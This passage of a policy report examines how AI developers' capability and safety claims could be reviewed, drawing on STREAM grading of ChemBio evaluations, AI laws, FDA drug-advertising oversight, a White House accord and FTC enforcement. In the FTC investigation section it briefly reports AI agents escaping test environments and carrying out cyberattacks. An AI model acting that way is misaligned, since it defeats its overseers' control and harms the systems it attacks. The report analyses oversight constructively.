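In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting independently, and then all three settled the differences. One person did the first grading of the Gemini report. The researchers also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

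| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

The developers fully met 8 of 23 criteria and at least partly met 16, when each criterion is scored on the best reporting from any of the three. The total is probably 23 rather than 28 because it counts only one kind of grader and one kind of comparison.

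None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included disclosing sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. These items are among the most useful for detecting a weak test.

The o3 report shows how the choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. Readers of the report would have missed this improvement, but OpenAI was not being evasive, because SecureBio had not published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the report.

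Google compared Gemini only with its earlier models, which showed that Gemini was better than those models but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version.

Anthropic reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

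The researchers helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it finds gaps. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests that typical reports were worse. All three reports came out before the standard did, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. The scores describe reporting in spring 2025, so they may be a poor guide to reports published now.

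### What the law requires

STREAM is voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have binding rules on statements about AI risk, but these are much less detailed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Required safety reporting, with penalties for false statements | A model report to the EU's AI Office before release, for companies that signed the code |
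| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's rule on statements applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. The attorney general enforces the law.

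The law covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving such things as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a developer misled hospitals about how often its model gets doses wrong, ordinary consumer law would apply instead.

SB 53 could apply to a developer that tests for weapons knowledge with one short prompt and then announces that its model is harmless. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is vague, so much will depend on what other developers normally do. Standards like STREAM could help a court decide whether a company's testing was reasonable.

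New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The attorney general will be able to sue large developers that fail to file the required reports or that make false statements.

The European code comes closest to treating under-elicitation as a fault. Companies that sign it promise to test with state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic attackers could do. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind developers of the most capable general-purpose models whether or not they sign. The AI Office receives the full model report, while the public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can also fine a company that gives it misleading information in response to a formal request.

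All of these arrangements allow some evidence to stay secret. Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### A discovery without details

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

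The agencies did not name the affected systems, leaving people to guess. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against the *newer* methods, so it was unclear whether the warning was about that research. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

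Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use and was separate from Anthropic's published research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

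On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves and announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses "while testing unreleased models" and had promptly told the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Listing the statement's messages, as NAD would, shows that other parties have confirmed some of them more fully than the rest.

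| Message | Outside support | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Some cryptography now in use is weak | US agencies and the NCSC | Nothing yet |
| The companies found the weaknesses separately | No named reviewer | Nothing |
| Their unreleased models are very good at this (implied) | No named reviewer | Nothing |
| The public faces no immediate threat | US agencies and the NCSC | Whether attacks appear later |
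| The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards | The NSA is urging operators to adopt post-quantum methods | Experts can study the standards, but without knowing the new attacks |
| Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 | None needed yet | Which methods their public websites use |

The British confirmation is strong evidence for the first message, although Whitehouse did not publicly explain how anyone had checked the mathematics. It does not support the third message. The statement also does not specify whether the models found the weaknesses alone or helped experts who already had a good idea where to look.

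Research of this kind can sometimes be made public. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks by its then unreleased model Claude Mythos, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Publication allowed outsiders to discuss the results, as Green (2026) did a day later in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. Withholding results is easier to justify when publication would expose systems that people depend on and cannot quickly replace.

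### Confidential proof with a public summary

McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave hazardous details out of its model report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. The procedure proposed below starts from this idea and adds safeguards against a reviewer who is careless or friendly to the developer.

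1. The developer writes a full record of the result, including prompts, failed attempts and the work people did. It publishes only a short code computed from the record, as with the sealed test plans, so that it can't change the record later.
2. It tells the people who can repair the problem.
3. At least two reviewers examine the record. The developer does not choose them all, and at least one works outside government.
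4. The reviewers test the result themselves where they can.
5. The developer publishes a summary that the reviewers have approved, along with any dissent.
6. It sets a date on which it will release the details or justify keeping them secret for longer.

The outside reviewer matters because a government may have its own reasons for secrecy. The NSA, for example, breaks codes as well as protecting them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the American process for weighing secrecy against public safety is not evenly balanced. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak.

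Reviewers can check some cryptographic attacks without learning the method. They create a fresh secret key, give the developer only what an attacker would see, and ask for the key. If there are 2^128 possible keys, a correct answer can't be a guess. This doesn't work for a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves it impractical. Reviewers would then have to read the mathematics or test the attack on a smaller version of the system.

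A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further, convincing anyone that a mathematical statement is true without revealing why. Researchers have begun to use such proofs to withhold results, but Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that Google's decision to keep a quantum computing breakthrough secret backfired. The technique also works only for claims that can be stated mathematically, such as that a key is broken. Whether an answer would help a terrorist can't be stated that precisely, so biological tests will still need human reviewers.

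A related technique could confirm which model produced a result. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to one model and later prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead is 70 to 95 times, so proving a test that normally costs $1,000 would cost roughly $70,000 to $95,000. The proof also wouldn't show how many other responses the company had thrown away.

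With invented details, a public summary might read:

> A model we have not released found a weakness in a widely used method of protecting data. We are withholding the name of the method and the attack until June 1, 2027, so that operators have time to switch. A government agency and a university cryptographer, whom we did not choose, read the full record. Each made a fresh key, and we broke both. The cryptographer thinks we should publish the details before June. The model proposed the main idea, and our staff corrected two errors. We gave the model 60 problems of this kind, and it solved only this one.

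Even then, the public has to rely on the reviewers. Nobody else can tell whether they were competent, whether the developer showed them all 60 attempts, or whether the danger justifies the delay. The published code proves only that the record has not changed since the code was computed, so it will still match if the developer left a failure out of the record beforehand.

The summary can also reveal too much. If only three methods fit the description, attackers will know where to look, so the reviewers may have to remove details that the public would want.

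### Are warnings of danger advertisements?

Skeptics argue that AI companies warn about their models because danger sounds impressive. GPT-2 is probably their best example. In February 2019, OpenAI announced this text-writing model and withheld the full version over concerns about malicious use, which brought it wide press coverage. The company released the full model that November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

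In their cryptography statement, Anthropic and OpenAI tell customers and investors that both companies have unreleased models of great mathematical ability. Outsiders cannot measure that ability. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, as Soghoian notes, Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and was proposing rules for future work. The companies therefore probably had an immediate interest in persuading people that such research should continue.

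The reply is that a warning can be useful to a company and also true. The NCSC, which sells no AI models, has confirmed the discovery. The companies have also taken on a cost by bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Apple, Amazon and other companies that claimed no part in the discovery also backed the faster move. However, their support is for new cryptography and is little evidence about anyone's models.

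OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch for misuse. That precaution may still have been sensible even if it turned out to be unnecessary. The episode shows that a company can gain publicity from a mistaken warning, which is a good reason to ask for evidence to support such warnings, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere.

A typical warning makes two claims, and separating them is more useful than arguing about motives. The first is that a system is weak, which a reviewer can confirm without assessing any AI model. The second is that the developer's model found the weakness. This is a capability claim, and the developer should have to support it like any other, by reporting the number of attempts and what people contributed. The cryptography announcement has good support for the first claim but very little public support for the second.

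A company that discovers a serious danger should tell the authorities at once, even if its evidence is incomplete, and should not be punished for an honest mistake. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith helps with this. Launch videos and investor presentations are less urgent, so the company should wait until reviewers have confirmed the result before including it in them.

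## Reviewing claims before and after publication

A reviewer can check a claim before or after it is published. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but it delays publication and gives the reviewer power over what a company may publish. Checking afterwards avoids both problems but may come too late for people who have already relied on the claim. American regulators mostly review drug advertising after it is published.

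### How FDA checks drug promotion

At drug companies, a committee of medical, legal and regulatory staff usually reviews each advertisement before anyone outside the company sees it. The medical staff compare its claims with the studies, the lawyers look for legal risk, and the regulatory staff compare its wording with the approved label. FDA's advertising regulation doesn't require this committee, but drug companies have one because mistakes are expensive.

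A drug company files each advertisement with FDA, along with the short Form FDA 2253, on the day the advertisement first runs. FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) may read it that week, months later or never.

A company that wants an opinion sooner can send OPDP a draft. The advice is optional but gives the company some protection. If FDA finds no violation in an advertisement and later changes its mind, 21 CFR 202.1(j) requires the agency to give the company a reasonable time to correct it before taking action.

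Companies must submit promotional material to FDA in advance for drugs with *accelerated approval*. FDA grants this approval for some serious diseases based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. While FDA is still reviewing the drug, the company must submit everything it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval. After that, it must generally submit new material at least 30 days before using it. FDA therefore scrutinizes promotion most closely when the evidence for a drug is least certain, and reviewers of AI claims could sensibly do the same.

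Even then, FDA is only reading the advertisement in advance. It can require approval only in the extraordinary circumstances that the statute allows for, and the regulation confines these to cases that meet three conditions:

1. FDA or the company has learned that the drug may cause deaths or serious damage, and the medical literature has not widely publicized this.
2. FDA has notified the company that its advertisements must include the information.
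3. The company has failed, within a reasonable time, to present an adequate plan for publicizing it to doctors.

The FDA also relies on tips. Under its Bad Ad program, which began in 2010, doctors and other health workers can report promotion they think is misleading. They hear claims that never appear in a company's filings, such as what a sales representative promises over dinner.

### What the letters show

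Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted 40 warning letters from the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) between 2017 and 2023, or fewer than six a year. Only seven of the letters concerned sponsored posts on social media. Drug companies file tens of thousands of promotional items every year. At 50,000 items a year, that would be about one letter for every 8,750 items.

That ratio shows how unlikely a company was to get a letter, but not how many advertisements were misleading, because OPDP does not choose what to read at random. Some companies may also have avoided misleading claims because OPDP might review them.

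In September 2025, the FDA announced that it was sending drug companies thousands of letters and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. The thousands were general warnings to remove misleading advertisements, so their number is not a count of violations. Tiber Creek Group reports that the FDA sent 30 more letters in March 2026 to telehealth companies selling compounded GLP-1 drugs, which are pharmacy-mixed versions of popular weight-loss and diabetes medicines. The FDA has clearly become more active, but the rise in letters doesn't show whether advertisements have improved, because it could come from stricter reading, more staff time or worse behavior by companies.

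Studies of the advertisements themselves are more informative. Public Citizen cites a 2018 study of 97 advertisements, in which about a quarter gave numbers for a drug's benefits and none gave numbers for its risks. In a study of television advertisements from 2015 and 2016, all showed distracting pictures, such as dancing actors, during the safety warnings, and 79 percent also showed text unrelated to safety at the same time.

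These advertisements came before FDA's 2023 rule against distracting sounds and pictures, so the results can't show whether that rule works. Public Citizen itself accepts that advertisements largely follow FDA's guidelines, though it quotes a description of the industry as "too often dismissive of the spirit" of the law. FDA doesn't require numbers, so a faster reviewer would not have caught their absence. For AI, this suggests deciding what a claim must disclose before spending much on reviewers.

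### Public Citizen's case for a ban

In July 2026 Public Citizen petitioned FDA to ban the advertising of prescription drugs to consumers. It argues that better enforcement cannot fix the problem, partly because an unlawful advertisement may run for months or years before FDA sends a letter. Public Citizen also argues that social media has too many posts for FDA to monitor, and that AI will make this worse by producing personalized advertisements.

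Public Citizen mainly argues that even accurate advertisements do harm, because they lead patients to press their doctors for drugs they don't need. In a 2003 study, patients who asked for an advertised drug were almost 17 times as likely to get a prescription as those who didn't. This is weak evidence on its own, since patients who ask for a drug may be the ones who need it. Public Citizen has better evidence from a 2005 experiment in which actors visited doctors and reported symptoms of either major depression or adjustment disorder, a usually milder reaction to stress. Doctors were more likely to prescribe an antidepressant to actors who asked for medication.

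The petition also describes a study of three drugs in Canada, which restricts such advertising but receives American television. The study linked the American advertisements to increased use of one drug, a bowel medicine that its maker later withdrew over heart risks.

Defenders of drug advertising reply that it brings people with untreated illnesses to a doctor. The 2005 experiment supports them too. Among the actors portraying patients with major depression, 98 percent of those who made a general request for medicine received at least minimally acceptable care, compared with 56 percent of those who made no request. But among the actors portraying patients with adjustment disorder, 55 percent of those who asked for a brand by name got an antidepressant, compared with 10 percent of those who made no request. Asking for a drug seems to reduce undertreatment and increase overtreatment, and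 a ban would probably reverse both effects.

The argument that review after publication comes too late applies fully to AI. Google's Gemini video had a million views in about a day, and Google took nine months to unlist it. The argument for a ban is much weaker for AI, because most people who buy an AI product are choosing it for themselves and have no doctor to pressure. A ban on capability claims would also deprive legislators and researchers of information they need about what models can do.

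### How two industries police themselves

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own reviewer, relies partly on complaints from competitors. This is useful because rivals know enough to spot a weak test and have a commercial reason to pay for the complaint. NAD promises fast-track decisions within 20 business days, but only for simple disputes, and other cases take months.

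The trade association for Britain's drug industry set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) in 1993 to handle complaints and enforce a code on promotion. British law forbids advertising prescription drugs to the public, so the authority deals largely with promotion to health professionals. Anyone can complain, including anonymously. The code requires a doctor or pharmacist to sign off promotional material before a company uses it, which gives the authority a named person to question.

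| | OPDP | NAD | PMCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | FDA staff, often after a filing or a tip | NAD staff, competitors and others | Anyone, as well as the authority |
| Typical speed | No fixed deadline | 20 business days on the fast track; otherwise months | Months; contested cases can take over a year |
| Who pays | Mainly taxpayers | Industry and challengers' fees | Drug companies, through levies and charges |
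| If a company refuses to comply | FDA can go to court | NAD refers the case to the FTC or another agency | Audits, public reprimands and suspension from the trade association |

Suspension is a real threat. In 2023 the trade association suspended Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, for two years. Suspension worked because membership was worth having, but AI developers have no comparable association that could suspend them.

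Complaints are also a poor way to find understated dangers. Rivals will complain if a developer exaggerates its model's coding ability, because they lose sales. But if it plays down the model's ability to break into computers, no customer will notice and rivals lose nothing. Rivals may even prefer to keep quiet, because their own tests could be just as weak. The developer's employees, contractors and outside testers are the most likely to know, so an AI version of Bad Ad should accept reports from them and keep their names secret.

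### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

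Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports.

None of the four parts deals with advertising, benchmark tables or demonstrations. The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). A company with excellent monitoring could pass that audit even if its launch video was misleading. It could also find a dangerous ability through careful monitoring and then describe it vaguely in the model report.

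In December the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these:

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold the board committee's first review of compliance |

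As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is real, and an auditor could design a company's controls and then declare that they work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that the developers can still decide how much oversight they get.

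Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The signatories left open the possibility that Congress would later turn the steps into law.

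Still, the accord could help check capability claims if companies added one step. The auditors will presumably need to see internal test records, so a company could ask its auditor to compare those records with its launch page and model report, and to publish any differences. This would add little to the cost of the audit. The six companies could agree on this step at the regular meetings they already plan to hold to set standards.

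### Who could review AI claims

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Can demand evidence and already polices deceptive claims | Usually acts after publication, and its test centers on consumers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Technical staff who test advanced models | Works with developers by agreement and cannot punish them |
| State attorneys general | Can act when Washington doesn't | Uneven expertise, and laws that differ between states |
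| Industry body | Fast, and rivals supply the expertise | Depends on its members for money and cooperation |
| Accredited outside evaluators | Can rerun the tests | The developer usually chooses and pays them |

The FTC has the best legal tools, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that it opened an investigation over the summer into the risks these companies' technology poses to consumers. Political support for a larger role is less certain. Duball noticed that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord.

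CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is better suited to claims about dangerous abilities because its staff can handle material that can't go in a public register. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of certain advanced models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A reviewer already examining an unreleased model could also check such claims in the draft model report.

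State attorneys general can act against misleading claims, as Texas's did against Pieces Technologies. They are a good backstop, but they would be poorly suited to keeping a register of claims because a developer would have to file the same claim in up to fifty states.

An industry body could start soonest because it needs no new law, but the companies paying for it might also control it. The Oversight Board, which wrote the open letter to AI developers *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), has direct experience with this problem. It reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through a trust. A trust makes it harder for a company to cut off a reviewer it dislikes, though the company still decides whether to add money later.

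Outside evaluators have a similar problem, and there is good evidence on how to reduce it. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. AI tests involve more judgment than pollution readings, so the effect might be smaller, but a reviewer could still assign and pay AI evaluators in this way.

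The most practical arrangement is probably to divide the work. An industry-funded body, with a majority of its board from outside the industry, would keep the register and hear complaints. It would assign accredited evaluators to rerun tests and pay them from a common fund. CAISI would handle claims about dangerous abilities, and the FTC and the states would deal with companies that ignored the body's decisions. Membership would have to be voluntary at first, so large customers would need to give developers a reason to join, for example by refusing to buy from companies that don't file.

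### Filing rules for AI claims

The rules proposed below borrow filing at first use for most claims and advance submission for those most likely to cause serious harm.

| Claim | When to file | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product claims and comparisons with rivals | On the day of first use | Screens the filing within 5 working days |
| Claims where an error could cost someone their health, job or a lot of money | 10 working days before use | Sends comments before launch |
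| Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability | 20 working days before use, with details kept confidential | Checks the elicitation and reruns part of the test |
| Urgent warnings of danger | Within 5 working days after publication | Checks the evidence without delaying the warning |

The first row would apply only to large developers, perhaps those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in California's AI safety law. The other rows would apply to companies of any size in the scheme, because a small company can sell a hospital a bad product. A company would not have to file anything for an executive's improvised answer in an interview unless it then used the answer in its marketing.

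Each filing would contain the claim as the audience will see it, the product version, a summary of the evidence and the name of the person who approved it. The internal reviewers should include someone who ran the tests, because a tester is more likely than a lawyer to notice, for example, that the claim "works offline" was true only of last month's version.

The reviewer could object to a claim but not block it. If the company published anyway, the register would show the objection beside the claim. This is weaker than requiring approval, and a buyer who never opens the register would miss the objection. But requiring approval would delay every launch until the reviewer had signed off, and a government reviewer with that power would also face constitutional limits. FDA's narrow exception suggests a compromise. A company that ignored a correction about a serious danger would need approval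 for all its related claims over the next year to stay in the scheme.

Suppose companies file 2,000 claims a year. Screening each one for two hours would take 4,000 hours, and fully retesting 5 percent of them, at 60 hours each, would take another 6,000. Six full-time staff could do this work, not counting time spent on complaints. Employing them would be a small expense for an industry this size.

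Retesting a random 5 percent of claims would miss most bad ones. If a company files four unsupported claims, the chance that the reviewer retests at least one is about 19 percent (1 − 0.95^4). If the reviewer retested a quarter of all claims, the chance would be 68 percent. A sensible reviewer would therefore retest few ordinary claims and many of those about health, money and dangerous abilities, and would use complaints to find unsupported claims that retesting missed.

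### One launch claim, from test to audit

Suppose the travel company wants to launch version 2.0 of its assistant on March 1, 2027. The scheme, the company and all the figures are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 1 | The company registers its test, and the registrar draws 100 requests |
| February 5 | The assistant books 91 trips correctly, stops before paying on 7 and pays for the wrong trip on 2 |
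| February 9 | Marketing drafts "Books your trip every time. Safe to give it your card." Internal reviewers remove "every time" |
| February 12 | The company files the revised line, because the claim about payment concerns customers' money |
| February 22 | The reviewer objects to "safe" |
| March 1 | The company launches with "Booked the right trip in 91 of 100 tests. Paid for the wrong one in 2" and files its video the same day |
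| March 4 | A rival complains about a travel blogger whom the company paid to post that the assistant "never gets it wrong" |
| March 9 | The company has the post removed and publishes a correction on the same account |
| April 12 | An evaluator opens an ordinary customer account, tries 100 new requests and gets 84 correct bookings |
| April 19 | The company changes its page to "175 of 200 tests" |

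The February objection rests on the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of wrong payments, which runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent when 2 payments in 100 are wrong. A family that books ten trips could therefore face anything from a small risk of at least one wrong payment to about an even chance (1 − 0.93^10 is 52 percent). The company could still have used the word "safe" at launch, but buyers could then have read the objection in the register, and the FTC would have had written proof that somebody had warned the company.

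The April result is harder to judge. The assistant scored 7 points lower on the second test than on the first, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13 percent of the time if the assistant were equally good in both. The evaluator has no good reason to accuse the company, so combining the two tests is the fairest correction. If the second score had been 70, chance would have been a very unlikely explanation. The evaluator would then ask for the February logs and check whether the company had given its registered test more computing time than customers get.

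## Sanctions, lawsuits and free-speech limits

If a company publishes a claim over the reviewer's objection, a voluntary scheme can do little more than record the objection in its register. Heavier sanctions have to come from a regulator, a court or a large customer.

### What the FTC can make a company pay

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5. It gets an order against the company, as it did with Workado, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of that order.

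Refunds are also hard to get. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC could not recover money through the court procedure it had relied on for decades. To recover money over an ordinary deceptive claim, the FTC must now win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

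The FTC can get money more quickly when a company breaks one of its specific rules. It has rules on telemarketing and on selling business opportunities, but none on describing what an AI product can do. This may be one reason so many of its AI cases involve small firms that promised customers an easy income.

Growth Cave told people that its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that, according to the FTC, customers had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write messages to buyers themselves. The proposed orders would bar the defendants from falsely claiming that AI will make a product more profitable, effective or efficient.

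Air AI claimed that its software could replace human customer-service staff and that small businesses could earn tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, according to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025). The FTC's case against the company ended in an $18 million judgment. The agency suspended nearly all of it in return for $50,000, or about 0.3 percent. The FTC usually does this when defendants can't pay, and the full amount becomes due if they lied about their finances.

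The FTC also won more than $20 million in judgments against the founders of Click Profit, which sold "AI-powered" online stores. Benesch reports that a fifth of Click Profit's customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned less than $2,500.

An order may also be set aside early. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that helping others to deceive was itself unlawful. The resulting order was meant to last twenty years, but the agency, under new leadership, set it aside after one, in December 2025, finding that the complaint had not shown a violation. The case concerned what Rytr's customers might do with the tool, so the reversal has little bearing on false claims of capability.

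A sanction deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of being caught times the cost of the sanction is greater than the gain from the claim. Suppose the travel company's misleading video earns it an extra $10 million, and it has a one in ten chance of being caught. If the only sanction is to give back the $10 million, the expected cost is $1 million and the video is still worth posting. The sanction would have to exceed $100 million to change that. Legal fees and lost customers add to the cost of being caught, but they probably don't raise it tenfold.

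The FTC could improve these odds without a new law. After ruling in a contested case that a practice is deceptive, it can formally notify other companies of the ruling and seek fines from those that then knowingly do the same. In 2023 it sent such notices about unsupported product claims to roughly 670 companies. Sending them to AI developers would cost little, though the FTC would still have to prove that a developer knew its conduct was unlawful.

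### The investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others

The FTC may now be turning to much larger companies. CBS News reports that the agency confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

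On October 14 the FTC sent the two companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites an unnamed source who said the subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

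On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators may compare the companies' safety promises with what happened, as they would in an ordinary deception case. But the FTC has not publicly identified any statement it considers misleading. It is also unclear whether the investigation covers benchmark scores, demonstrations or model reports, which other companies it will reach, and whether it will lead to a lawsuit. A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean anyone has found a violation.

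### Customers, competitors and investors

Customers can sue under state consumer law, usually as a group because each has lost too little to hire a lawyer. Apple has proposed to pay $250 million to settle the class action over the Apple Intelligence features it advertised before they were ready. That is far more than any sum in the FTC cases above, but less than one day of Apple's profit, which was about $112 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Many software customers can't join class actions because they agreed to individual arbitration when they signed up.

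Competitors can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. A court can stop the advertisement, award damages and make the advertiser hand over profits. A competitor doesn't need to show how consumers understood a claim that is literally false, but if the claim is true but misleading, it usually needs a survey showing that a substantial share of consumers took away the false message. A rival of the travel company would therefore want to run something like the randomized experiment described earlier, with and without "2 of 40" on the screen.

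A regulator's approval doesn't necessarily prevent such a suit. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice seller POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3 percent pomegranate juice, even though FDA's rules cover juice labels. A competitor could likewise sue an AI developer over a claim that a reviewer had approved. But competitors have little reason to sue a developer for understating a danger, and consumers cannot sue under the Lanham Act.

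Investors have the strongest protection. In the Securities and Exchange Commission's first AI cases, in 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid modest fines totaling $400,000. In January 2025 the commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders required human help. Presto paid no fine, partly because it had cooperated.

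Misleading investors about AI can lead to criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud for telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero, that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand, and that Saniger had raised more than $40 million. Each of the two charges carries up to twenty years in prison. If a company staged the same demonstration for shoppers, the FTC could probably get only an order.

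A company that sells shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter rule. Buyers can recover losses caused by a material false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits also doesn't cover these offerings. Curi notes that Anthropic began pitching its offering to investors on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. Developers preparing to go public may have more reason to check the capability claims in their prospectus than those they make elsewhere.

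### Larger fines in Britain and Europe

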